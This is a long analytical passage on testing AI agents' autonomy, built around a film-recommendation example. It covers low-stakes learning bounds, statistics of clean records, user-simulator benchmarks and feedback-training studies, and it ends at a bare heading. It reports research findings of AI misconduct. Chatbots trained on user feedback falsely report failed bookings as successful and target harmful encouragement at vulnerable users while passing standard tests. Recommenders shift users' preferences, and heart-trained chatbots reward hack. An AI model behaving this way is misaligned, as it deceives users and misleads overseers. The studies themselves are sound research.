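The rule assumes that the viewer knows the answer, which she may not if she has no settled preference, and it ignores what the agent learns from an answer or a mistake. This learning is a large part of the argument for starting with films. At a *p* of 0.92, the film agent makes about eight mistakes in 100 evenings. Those mistakes cost £16, compared with £20 for asking 100 questions, and the developers can learn something from each one about how the agent goes wrong. A booking agent that meets its threshold makes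 fewer than one mistake in 2,500 bookings on average. Its developers might wait years to see how it fails, and each mistake would cost £500.

### A formal definition of low stakes

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed defining a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. All that matters is the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

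The formal version considers an agent that makes *T* decisions. No single decision can change expected utility by more than ρ, assuming that the agent decides well from then on. The agent acts on what it learns from data *k* decisions after collecting it. Christiano's target is a total loss within O(ρk√T), compared with an agent that serves people's interests throughout, where O means "up to a constant factor".

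Because of the assumption about later decisions, he can split the total loss into the amount lost from each decision. Suppose ideal choices on three evenings are worth 2.40 in total. If the agent makes the first choice and the other two are ideal, the total is 2.35. It stays at 2.35 if the agent also makes the second choice, and falls to 2.25 if it makes all three. The loss of 0.15 is therefore 0.05 from the first choice, nothing from the second and 0.10 from the third. Each amount includes any effect on later evenings, so a single choice with lasting consequences can make ρ large.

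The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which studies learners that keep updating as they make decisions. If the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), then under a standard training method the total loss grows in proportion to √T, so the loss per decision shrinks over time. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so Christiano offers no proof for them, but he expects a similar result as long as training can find a well-behaved agent about as easily as a badly behaved one.

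If ρ is 0.10, *k* is 100 and the constant factor is taken as 1, the bound on the total is 10√T. The bound per decision is then 10/√T, which is 1 after 100 decisions, 0.10 after 10,000 and 0.01 after a million. The first two figures add no guarantee, because no single decision can lose more than 0.10. The bound is informative only when *T* is greater than *k*². For a viewer who watches one film an evening, that takes more than 27 years when *k* is 100. If the agent retrains every week, *k* is 7 and the bound becomes informative after 49 evenings. Testing autonomy where mistakes do little harm is therefore of limited use unless the agent also learns from those mistakes quickly.

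The definition also excludes any system that could rapidly corrupt its own training or take control of resources. A film agent that could rewrite the viewing log or change the rating screen might not qualify, even if the films were harmless.

### What retraining cannot correct

In his argument for the bound, Christiano assumes a correct objective, one that lets the developers calculate how each decision affects what people actually want. He chose the low-stakes setting because it separates finding such an objective from preparing a system for situations it wasn't trained on. If a child joins the household, the film agent will choose badly for a few weeks until it has retrained on the new evenings, which is tolerable because each mistake does little harm.

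Retraining doesn't correct a wrong objective. Suppose the film agent retrains every evening, so *k* is 1, and ρ is again 0.10. With a correct objective, the bound on its total loss over 10,000 evenings is 0.10 × 100 = 10. Suppose instead that the developers reward minutes watched, and the films that maximise minutes are on average 0.05 worse for the viewer than the best choice. The total loss is then 0.05 × 10,000 = 500, and the average loss per evening never falls, because more retraining only makes the agent better at keeping her watching. If her tastes are unsettled, there may not be one correct objective.

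Christiano thinks a world can be unsafe even when the stakes of each decision are low. He describes a society with so many safeguards that every big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. That society could still deteriorate badly if people couldn't understand what the AI systems were doing in each piece.

### How much autonomy to allow

Feng and colleagues apply similar reasoning to their five levels of autonomy. They match level 4, where the user acts as an approver, to work with many small decisions because wrong ones do little damage. They recommend level 1, where the user directs everything, for high-stakes expert work in which inaccurate actions have serious consequences and someone has to be accountable.

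Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5, the observer's level, may outweigh its benefits in most cases. One reason is that small errors compound. If an agent plans a film night in ten steps and gets each step right 98% of the time, the whole plan is right only about 82% of the time. The *p* in the act-or-ask rule therefore has to cover the whole plan. They make exceptions for closed environments that contain the consequences, and for tasks so complex that the user's involvement would make the result worse.

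They also ask how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. This matters because an agent can't apply the act-or-ask rule without an estimate of *L*. A button that rents one film for £4 may look much like one that starts a monthly subscription.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people rise as people give up more control. They define full autonomy as the ability to write and run new code beyond limits set in advance. A film agent that starts a film every evening without asking could be at Feng and colleagues' level 5, but it would not be fully autonomous in this sense if it could use only functions that its developers wrote. Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control, so their conclusion doesn't rule out testing autonomy on films, although several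 of their arguments apply to such tests.

Operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. People are also more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is usually right. A viewer whose agent chooses well on 95 evenings out of 100 has little reason to check its choices on the other five. MIT Media Lab's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* reports that Maes is still optimistic about agents but thinks "extremely naive" engineers neglect how people interact with them. It also mentions users' misplaced confidence.

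Mitchell and colleagues' most dramatic example is a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people exposed the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for human checks on nuclear weapons, but it has little bearing on recommending films. They base their wider conclusion on a review of research, products and marketing, which they sorted by the values at stake. The review identifies plausible harms but does not measure how often they happen. They acknowledge that some researchers want full autonomy because it might help explain human intelligence or counterbalance human error. They answer that people should keep some control even over far more capable systems.

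The stakes also depend on what an agent can access. Maes and Kozierok's mail clerk sorted messages into folders, and its typical mistake was to put one in the wrong folder. *Agentic Email*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, explains why letting a current agent use e-mail is much riskier. The agent reads messages from strangers, has access to sensitive information and can send messages, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Many services also send password resets by e-mail, so someone who tricks the agent might get into the user's other accounts. A film agent that can read the viewer's inbox, perhaps to look for cinema bookings, carries the same risks. Its developers have to include them when they estimate the stakes, even if its main task is only to choose films.

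### Small harms that add up

If acting is cheaper than asking for each viewer, it is cheaper for all of them together, so a large audience alone is no reason to abandon the rule. A choice that wastes five pence worth of each viewer's evening costs £50,000 an evening across a million viewers, or about £18 million a year, but asking them all would cost £200,000 an evening.

The objection is stronger when harms get worse as they accumulate. One late night a month does the viewer little harm, but twenty might affect her work. Suppose *n* late nights in a month cost her 0.01*n*² pounds. The first costs a penny, so an agent that treats every night as the first would estimate the cost of twenty at 20 pence, when it is actually £4. The eleventh late night alone adds 21 pence, which is more than a question costs. The agent would need to keep count to know that it should ask by then, because it would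 never ask if it judged each evening separately.

Retraining helps only if the harm shows up in the data. A viewing log shows when someone stays up late watching, but it may not show a gradual narrowing of their taste, and it doesn't show the loss to a film-maker whose work the agent never recommends. An update to a shared model also affects all its users at once, so a bad update can do widespread harm even if each film choice matters little. Developers can reduce this risk by giving an update to a few viewers first and waiting long enough for slow effects to appear.

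### How much a clean record proves

If the film agent chooses well on thirty evenings in a row, its developers can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 10%. Suppose it fails with probability *q* on each decision and the decisions are independent. The probability of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *q*)^n, which falls to about 5% when *q* is 3/*n*, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. A clean record of *n* trials therefore rules out, at that confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/*n*.

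That is just enough for films at £2 a mistake. With a question still costing 20 pence, more expensive decisions need far longer records:

| Cost of a mistake | *p* needed to act alone | Clean trials needed | Cost of three mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 0.90 | 30 | £6 |
| £10 | 0.98 | 150 | £30 |
| £50 | 0.996 | 750 | £150 |
| £500 | 0.9996 | 7,500 | £1,500 |

The last column shows what it costs to find out that an agent isn't good enough. An agent exactly on the borderline would make about three mistakes in that many trials, which would cost £6 with films and £1,500 with festival trips. This is a strong practical reason to begin with films.

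At one decision a day, 7,500 trials take more than twenty years. Developers can pool viewers to finish sooner, but the trials may then not be independent. Suppose 250 viewers each have thirty good evenings. If a viewer's evenings tend to succeed or fail together, because the agent either has or hasn't learned her taste, the 7,500 evenings are equivalent to closer to 250 independent trials. With 250 trials, the limit on the failure rate is 1.2%, thirty times too high for the trips.

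Frequent retraining causes another difficulty because each update creates a slightly different agent. If the film agent retrains every week, one viewer supplies only seven trials of each version, and a week without failures rules out only failure rates above about 35%. Developers can combine the weeks if they assume that updates never make the agent worse, but that assumption is part of what they wanted to test. Rapid retraining therefore improves Christiano's bound but makes a record without failures harder to interpret.

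Developers also can't count failures they can't see. Suppose they count every finished film as a success, and the viewer finishes 300 in a row. The upper limit on the rate of unfinished films is then 1%. But if only one bad choice in ten makes her stop watching, the upper limit on the rate of bad choices is 10%, and the developers can't tell from the log how many she sat through. Feng and colleagues propose a test of autonomy that has the same problem. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with more and more help from a user, until it reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of help it needs determines its level of autonomy. With films, the developers would first have to decide what counts as success, and a generous definition would make almost any agent look ready for level 5.

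The developers can get better evidence by choosing evenings at random and asking viewers about them the next day. At 20 pence a question, 300 answers cost £60. If no answer reports a bad choice, the 1% limit applies to viewers' next-day judgements, which are much closer to what the developers wanted to know. The developers must still decide whether the next day is the right time to ask.

### From films to costlier decisions

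Even a long and honest record with films may be weak evidence of how an agent will handle other decisions. One agent might be reliable at everything, while another is just as reliable with films but gets 5% of travel bookings wrong. Both are equally likely to produce a spotless film record, so the record can't help anyone tell them apart. A spotless record helps rule out an unreliable agent only if that agent is also bad at choosing films.

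There are good reasons to expect such differences. Few people gain anything by tricking an agent that can only choose films, but fraudsters have a reason to try once it can spend money. The user's preferences may also be harder to infer, since Slovic found that people construct their preferences most when a choice is important, complex or unfamiliar. The agent's confidence estimates might be accurate at around 0.9, where film choices test them, but badly wrong at 0.9996.

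Feng and colleagues account for this limit in their proposal for autonomy certificates. Outside bodies would issue these certificates to state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change in the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, so a film agent that gained the ability to book travel would need a new assessment. Christiano similarly treats preventing catastrophes as a separate problem that success in low-stakes settings would not solve.

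Defenders of low-stakes testing can reply that an agent's failures in low-stakes tasks predict how it will behave in high-stakes ones better than its successes do. If a film agent ignores an instruction to stop, or claims 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, nobody should let it book travel until its developers have found out why. Discovering such a fault with films costs a few pounds. This argument is convincing, but it supports using films to reject bad agents more than to approve good ones.

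With Maes and Kozierok's separate thresholds, a user could let the agent start films on its own, keep approving rentals herself, and forbid it to book anything. She could then extend its freedom to one kind of action at a time, as it builds a track record for each.

Developers can also reduce the cost of mistakes in expensive decisions. If the viewer can cancel 95% of wrong bookings without charge, the average cost of a mistake falls from £500 to £25. The agent then needs a *p* of 0.992 instead of 0.9996, and 375 clean trials instead of 7,500. This doesn't depend on how well success with films carries over. But the viewer has to notice the mistake before the cancellation period ends, and the method can't help with irreversible actions, such as sending a private message to the wrong person.

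## Experiments with simulated users and simulated shops

A user simulator is a program that stands in for the viewer. Researchers can test 7,500 bad film recommendations on it in an afternoon without wasting a real viewer's time. It also removes the main difficulty of a subjective goal, because the researchers write the viewer's preferences into the program before the experiment begins and can check each recommendation against a known right answer.

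*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two further reasons for simulating users. Records of past sessions can't show how users would react to a new recommender. And nobody can see a real user's internal preferences, so researchers can test a method of estimating them only on simulated users, whose preferences they know.

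However, the simulator's designers have to invent those preferences and the rules for how the user answers questions, changes her mind and gives feedback. An agent's score therefore depends on these choices as well as on the agent.

### Finding out what a user wants

*ChatShop* (2024), an early test of shopping agents, used a language model as the shopper, on the hypothesis that such models had become good enough to play this role. This removed the need for a person in every test conversation. Later simulators made the shopper harder to serve. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserBench*, gave their simulated users vague goals that were revealed gradually. *AcCoRD* (2026) added preferences that the shop cannot satisfy, for which the shopper has a fallback, and preferences for niche options that the shopper would be unlikely to think of alone.

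In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) object that most such tests still assume an expert user. The simulated shopper may begin with a vague request, but she can answer any question about what she wants, so an agent does best by asking her many questions. Their own user model, CoPref, is based on the view that people construct preferences as they go.

CoPref gives each user a target item, such as one particular film. Her preferred value on every feature is the value that the target has. At turn *t*, however, she has formed a preference on only some of the features, and Saracay and colleagues call this set her preference state, *S_t*. The agent's messages can add features to it. What the agent has to do depends on the type of feature, in a classification that economists developed in the 1970s:

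| Type of feature | What lets the user form a preference | Example from films |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Genre |
| Experience | Seeing real examples | Whether the story builds slowly |
| Credence | An explanation | Whether the film passes the Bechdel test |

Examples and explanations can also bring out search features, but questions never bring out the other two types. If the film agent asks a viewer whether she cares about the Bechdel test, she can't answer until she knows that it concerns whether two women in the film talk about something other than a man.

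CoShop, the benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built on this model, has 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each user comes from a real customer's records, and the target is the last item that the customer bought or rated at least four stars out of five. A test has four stages:

1. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns. It can ask up to 20 questions and show her up to ten items.
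2. It searches the catalogue on its own, retrieving up to 250 items.
3. It writes a report that recommends five items.
4. The user picks one, relying on the report and on whatever preferences she has formed by then.

The agent succeeds if she picks the target. These are the success rates:

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
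| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Poor searching doesn't explain these scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% across the three domains when it received all of the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to learn them by talking to the user. In an intermediate test with users who could answer any question, GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0%, compared with 27.7% with CoPref users.

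The figures for films show why asking questions is not enough. The average film user begins with preferences on fewer than two of about 88 relevant features. Only about nine of the 88 are search features, so an agent that only asked questions could bring out roughly 10% of what the user wants. Well-described examples could bring out about 90%, but the best model reached 40%.

All five models showed examples, but they often repeated features the user had already mentioned. None volunteered explanations, so users formed no preferences about credence features. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to ask the user to confirm something she had already said clearly. Claude Haiku 4.5 described items that were not in the catalogue in 47% of its conversations.

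On clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target item in 65% of its reports, and 56% of users picked it. So for every 100 users, 35 never saw the right item and nine saw it but chose something else. Both kinds of failure can happen when the agent and user talk too little about features the user hadn't considered. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Giving it the user's past ratings did not help, and its success rate on films fell from 46% to 24%.

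The test is harsher than real shopping in at least two ways. First, picking a film the user would have loved counts as a failure unless it is the target. Second, the rule that sorts features into types gives some odd results. It treats a feature as a search feature if the customer chose it unusually often, and as a credence feature if it is rare in the catalogue or she chose it less often than average. This makes the author's name a credence feature for all 100 readers, so a simulated reader can't prefer an author until the agent has explained something, although most real readers could name a favourite. This may explain some of the low scores on books.

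### Learning from one recommendation to the next

A CoShop user meets the agent only once, but the film agent meets its viewer every evening and should improve with experience. In *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents improve over repeated interactions. Each simulated customer was based on a written description, for example of a 59-year-old woman in Minneapolis with curly hair. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, used the description to score every product in a category from 0 to 100, and the average of their scores served as the customer's true preference for that product. GPT-4o also played the customer in conversation.

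The agent asked questions, recommended a product and received a comment in the customer's own words. It then moved on to another product category with the same customer, and could still see the earlier conversations. The agent's regret was the score of the customer's best product minus the score of the product it recommended.

Five models went through ten such episodes, with 40 repetitions each. They all did better than picking at random and much worse than a model that had read the customer's description. None made better recommendations over the ten episodes, but they generally asked fewer questions as they went on. GPT-4o seemed slightly more confident by the tenth episode, without good reason.

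Agents may have improved little because shopping for one product, such as hair gel, doesn't teach them much about shopping for another, such as rice. To show that learning was possible, Yang and colleagues assembled by hand a sequence of ten episodes in which regret fell from 45 to 0. By the end, the agent was asking how much the customer valued natural materials and sustainability, which matters for many kinds of product. But the researchers had searched for episodes with lower regret than the one before, so the decline shows only that a good sequence exists, not how often an agent would find one.

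The answer key could also be wrong about what a woman in Minneapolis would like, even though the two models scored products consistently. Repeated scoring of the same products changed the scores by only 4.1 points on average, compared with a typical spread of 25.4 points within a category. The five agents date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may learn better. However, *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark from a different team, reports that agents still struggle to personalise when users' requests are vague and their histories are noisy.

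### Recommenders that change their users

The agents in those tests tried to discover fixed preferences. A second line of experiments, mostly from 2021 to 2024, gave simulated users preferences that could change and rewarded the agent for feedback.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) explains the mechanism with two students, Alice and Bob. Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for them, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The user's actual interests are therefore a hidden variable that affects clicks. The recommendations may also affect those interests, since what people read can change what interests them.

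Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a service that recommends political content. A Q-learning agent consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, and then succeeded more reliably by serving content that matched their new views. They call this user tampering, and argue that it is not prevented by remedies for reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal. No practical redesign of the agent's records easily removes the link between users' interests and their clicks, and a recommender that ignored this link could not personalise its recommendations.

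Carroll and colleagues tried to measure and limit such shifts. In their simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between its direction and her taste. The value ranges from 1 for an exact match to −1 for the opposite direction. Users start with tastes near 130°, but they choose less randomly when their tastes are near 80° or 270°, which makes them easier to serve there. If the recommender moves a user from 130° to 270° and then shows her items at 270°, each item is worth 1 by her new taste but about −0.77 (the cosine of 140°) by her old one, and a measure of engagement records only the first value.

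The researchers therefore scored each recommender by the user's taste at the time, her starting taste, and the taste she would have developed with random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They trained some recommenders on engagement alone and others on the sum of all three scores, which penalises them for moving the user away from the other two tastes. The totals were:

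| Recommender | Taste at the time | Starting taste | Taste after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead without a penalty produced the most engagement but the worst scores when judged by the other two tastes. Adding the penalty fixed those scores but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company might disagree.

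A real service could not use these scores directly, because it doesn't know its users' true tastes. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated sessions to estimate tastes from the lists that users saw and the items they chose. They used the network both to train recommenders and to evaluate them. Its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the score of the worst one. For that recommender, which planned ahead without a penalty, the estimated combined score was 7.17 and the true score was 3.36. With the penalty, the estimate was 15.15 and the true score was 15.52.

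Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the agent would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiment shows that this incentive can lead to manipulation and that a penalty can reduce it. It does not show how often real recommenders face such a setting.

### A toy society

Recommendations also affect people other than the user. In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) simulated a small society in which people repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. People copy neighbours who do better, and they can ask a recommender to replace a neighbour who defects. Carvalho measured engagement by the number of replacements and the good of society by the final share of cooperators.

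In this society, people ask for recommendations only when they are unhappy with a neighbour, so a recommender rewarded for requests benefits when people keep defecting. Recommenders trained to maximise replacements usually left few cooperators, though in networks of 30 people about half cooperated. Most real services are not rewarded so directly for users' disappointment. Dating apps may come closest, since a happy couple no longer needs the service.

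Carvalho then let 1,000 simulated people switch recommenders by copying successful neighbours. When everyone had to use the engagement recommender, 6% ended up cooperating. When a tenth of the population started with a recommender that suggested only cooperators, it spread to more than half the population, and 47% cooperated. This suggests that competition could curb a bad recommender, but the result depends heavily on the simple rules used in place of trained recommenders. Carvalho had been unable to train policies for networks that large, so a rule that suggested people at random stood in for the engagement maximiser. The helpful recommender therefore competed against one that did nothing to keep its users. Carvalho also raises the possibility that a recommender could treat people well until it dominates and then exploit them.

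### Training language models on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar experiment with chatbots. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, picked out those with especially good or bad feedback, and trained the chatbot towards the good ones and away from the bad.

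In one of their four settings, the user asks a chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give poor feedback when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, or carried on as if it had never tried to book. This setting could easily apply to a film agent that buys cinema tickets.

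The chatbot behaved worse in the other settings. It learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions users were considering, and to agree with extreme political opinions. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after the same kind of training.

At first every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about someone's personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore reran that setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to behave harmfully with them and properly with everyone else.

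A hypothetical example shows why training favours giving harmful advice only to the users who reward it. Suppose 98% of users reward good advice with 1 point and harmful advice with 0, and the other 2% do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns 0.98 on average, while giving everyone harmful advice earns 0.02. A policy that tells the two groups apart and gives each the advice it rewards earns 1, which is only 0.02 more than good advice for everyone but is the highest possible average.

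The change would hardly affect averages over all users, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it because they don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. A random sample of 150 conversations with actual users would have about a 95% chance of including at least one with a vulnerable user, but someone reading them would still have to recognise the problem. In the experiments, language models used as judges recognised open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler steering.

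Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in ordinary safety training data, but even when it made up three-quarters of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems. It also improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. They also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which a check for false claims alone would miss.

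### Agents that shop for the user

When an agent buys something on a user's behalf, researchers can simulate the shop instead of the customer. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) does this with ACES, which pairs a shopping agent that can read images with a mock online shop. The researchers vary the shop at random and measure how the agent's choices change, which shows what causes those choices. They don't try to judge which product is right.

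Suppose an agent has to buy one of eight equally good mugs, and the researchers shuffle their positions each time. If position had no effect, the agent would choose the mug in each position 12.5% of the time. If being first adds 0.7 to a mug's score in the multinomial logit model, the agent chooses the first mug about 22% of the time. The researchers can also vary prices. If each extra pound lowers a mug's score by 0.1, being first is worth as much as a £7 discount, and the user may pay more for a mug because of its position on the page. The same method can measure the effect of a label such as "sponsored" or "bestseller".

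A fixed shop can't show how sellers would respond to such habits. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* predicts that sellers will use their own agents to tailor product listings to buyers' agents. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) warns that platforms or sellers may adjust product data to get past an agent's checks.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates both customers and businesses. Agents for each side search, make enquiries, negotiate and complete transactions, using synthetic data about what each customer wants and what each business offers. Because the researchers know what the customers want, they can calculate how much the market benefits each customer and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias.

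Such a market can reveal whether agents habitually accept the first offer. Suppose five businesses reply to a customer, and each offer is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 10. On average, the best offer is worth 8.3 and the first is worth 5. If customers' agents usually took the first offer, businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell. Offers would then get worse, which would hurt customers further.

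A shopping agent also has to judge whether it may buy at all. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests this with a scale of actions: recommending a product, shortlisting it, putting it in the cart, checking out and purchasing it. In one condition, the instructions say that the user has delegated the purchase and doesn't want interruptions "unless truly necessary", and that stopping at a recommendation leaves the task unfinished. Another condition leaves out the delegation so that the researchers can separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the product.

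One safeguard in the study uses a cheaper second model, which is given only the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If its output indicates too little support for buying, the software limits the agent to asking for confirmation. The second model isn't given the instruction to complete the purchase, so that instruction can't bias its output. A film agent could use the same safeguard for rentals. Its record might show that the viewer loves the director, which is a good reason to suggest the film but doesn't establish that she agreed to spend £4.

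Sun thinks people will delegate shopping more readily than entertainment, because the value of a purchase lies in its outcome, while nobody can watch a film for someone else. This seems right about watching, but many people would gladly hand over the chore of choosing the film.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

According to Sun, researchers who simulate conversations with recommenders tend to assume that users are perfectly rational, have fixed preferences and express themselves clearly. Real users change their minds, give ambiguous feedback and abandon tasks halfway. Sun doesn't measure how much this matters, but the criticism applies to several of the experiments above. A CoPref user, for instance, forms each preference after a single suitable message and never revises it.

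Saracay and colleagues compared part of their model with people. They asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help on at least one feature, which is evidence against the assumption in earlier simulators that users are experts. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation, whereas in CoPref a suitable message always leads the simulated user to state one.

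The comparison is also easier than the benchmark in some respects. Participants asked for the kind of help they wanted, whereas a CoShop agent has to guess. Any written answer counted as a preference, and the study didn't check whether participants still held it later or would have bought the sweater. CoShop introduces its own errors because it uses a language model to identify which features the agent's message mentioned. The model was correct for 74% of questions and 94% of items, so an agent could ask a good question and get no credit for it.

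Agents trained on simulated users and then used by real ones would provide better evidence. Saracay and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in which training agents with simulated users whose preferences form a hierarchy improved the satisfaction of real users. A simulator can evidently be useful for training without accurately copying a person, but its scores still can't be treated as satisfaction rates.

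Errors in the simulator matter more for some claims than for others. The result on false booking reports assumes only that simulated users can't see the tool's error message and dislike bad news, which is true of many real customers. The targeting result assumes only that a small minority of users reward harmful encouragement, and Williams and colleagues cite a separate, lower-stakes study in which human evaluators were also misled. Their setting for advice on harmful actions is weaker evidence because it assumes that users who take the action enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic.

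The size of the preference shifts in Carroll and colleagues' table depends almost entirely on the simulator, since the researchers decided where on the circle users would become easy to serve. CoShop's success rates would also change with a different rule for sorting features, but any reader can see the invented products and missing explanations in the agents' messages.

ACES studies the agent's own choices, so it has no simulated user whose tastes could differ from a real user's. Its results depend on how closely the mock shop resembles a real one, and real sellers can rewrite their listings as soon as they learn what the agents tend to pick.

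## Trials with real users

In a trial with real users, researchers don't have to invent the users' tastes. The trial is usually an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a system and compares what they do. Random assignment lets the company conclude that the version caused the difference. With real users, though, satisfaction is hidden, so the company has to compare the versions on reactions, behaviour or survey answers, which are often the signals it used for training.

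### A chatbot trained on heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested this kind of training on Meta AI, their company's chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often give them as they finish a chat.

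The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up and thumbs-down after checking which new users were still active in their second week. When the share of a user's first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy talking to a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the largest increase the researchers achieved would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, because a 28% rise in a rate of 0.1% adds 0.028 percentage points.

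Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. They collected a million replies, each with up to ten turns of conversation and a label for whether it got a heart, and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. The model ranked a reply with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals because users seldom give refusals a heart.

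They then trained three versions of the chatbot. In each, a reward model for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and one for safety had a weight of 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt, and the update moved it towards the best-scoring one, with the usual penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

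| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million messages, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although a few users may have given many of the hearts.

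Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model produces Bradley-Terry scores, where only differences count. If the scores are on the formula's usual scale, the gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer replies from the version with no weight on hearts about 56% of the time. Against the version with a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 52%. The losses are modest, and they come from a model's predictions of what annotators would prefer, not from users.

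The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but not noticeably longer. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. The version with the largest weight sometimes closed a conversation for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

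In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Han and colleagues call the extra goodbyes reward hacking, but they explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If the doubled rate also held in the live test, raising the share of messages with goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Much of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to classify as reward hacking or real improvement. Someone who writes to a chatbot after a bad day may well want a warm reply, but warmth can turn into flattery, as it did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

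For a recommender, asking fewer questions is a bigger problem than saying goodbye. A film agent that says "Enjoy the film, goodnight!" without first asking whether the nine-year-old can follow subtitles might get a heart from the user, even if the family abandons the film half an hour later. Han and colleagues counted the equivalent of that heart in their chatbot experiment. They don't report whether users of the three versions returned at different rates, and they name retention and trust as signals to try in future.

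### A correlation of 0.95

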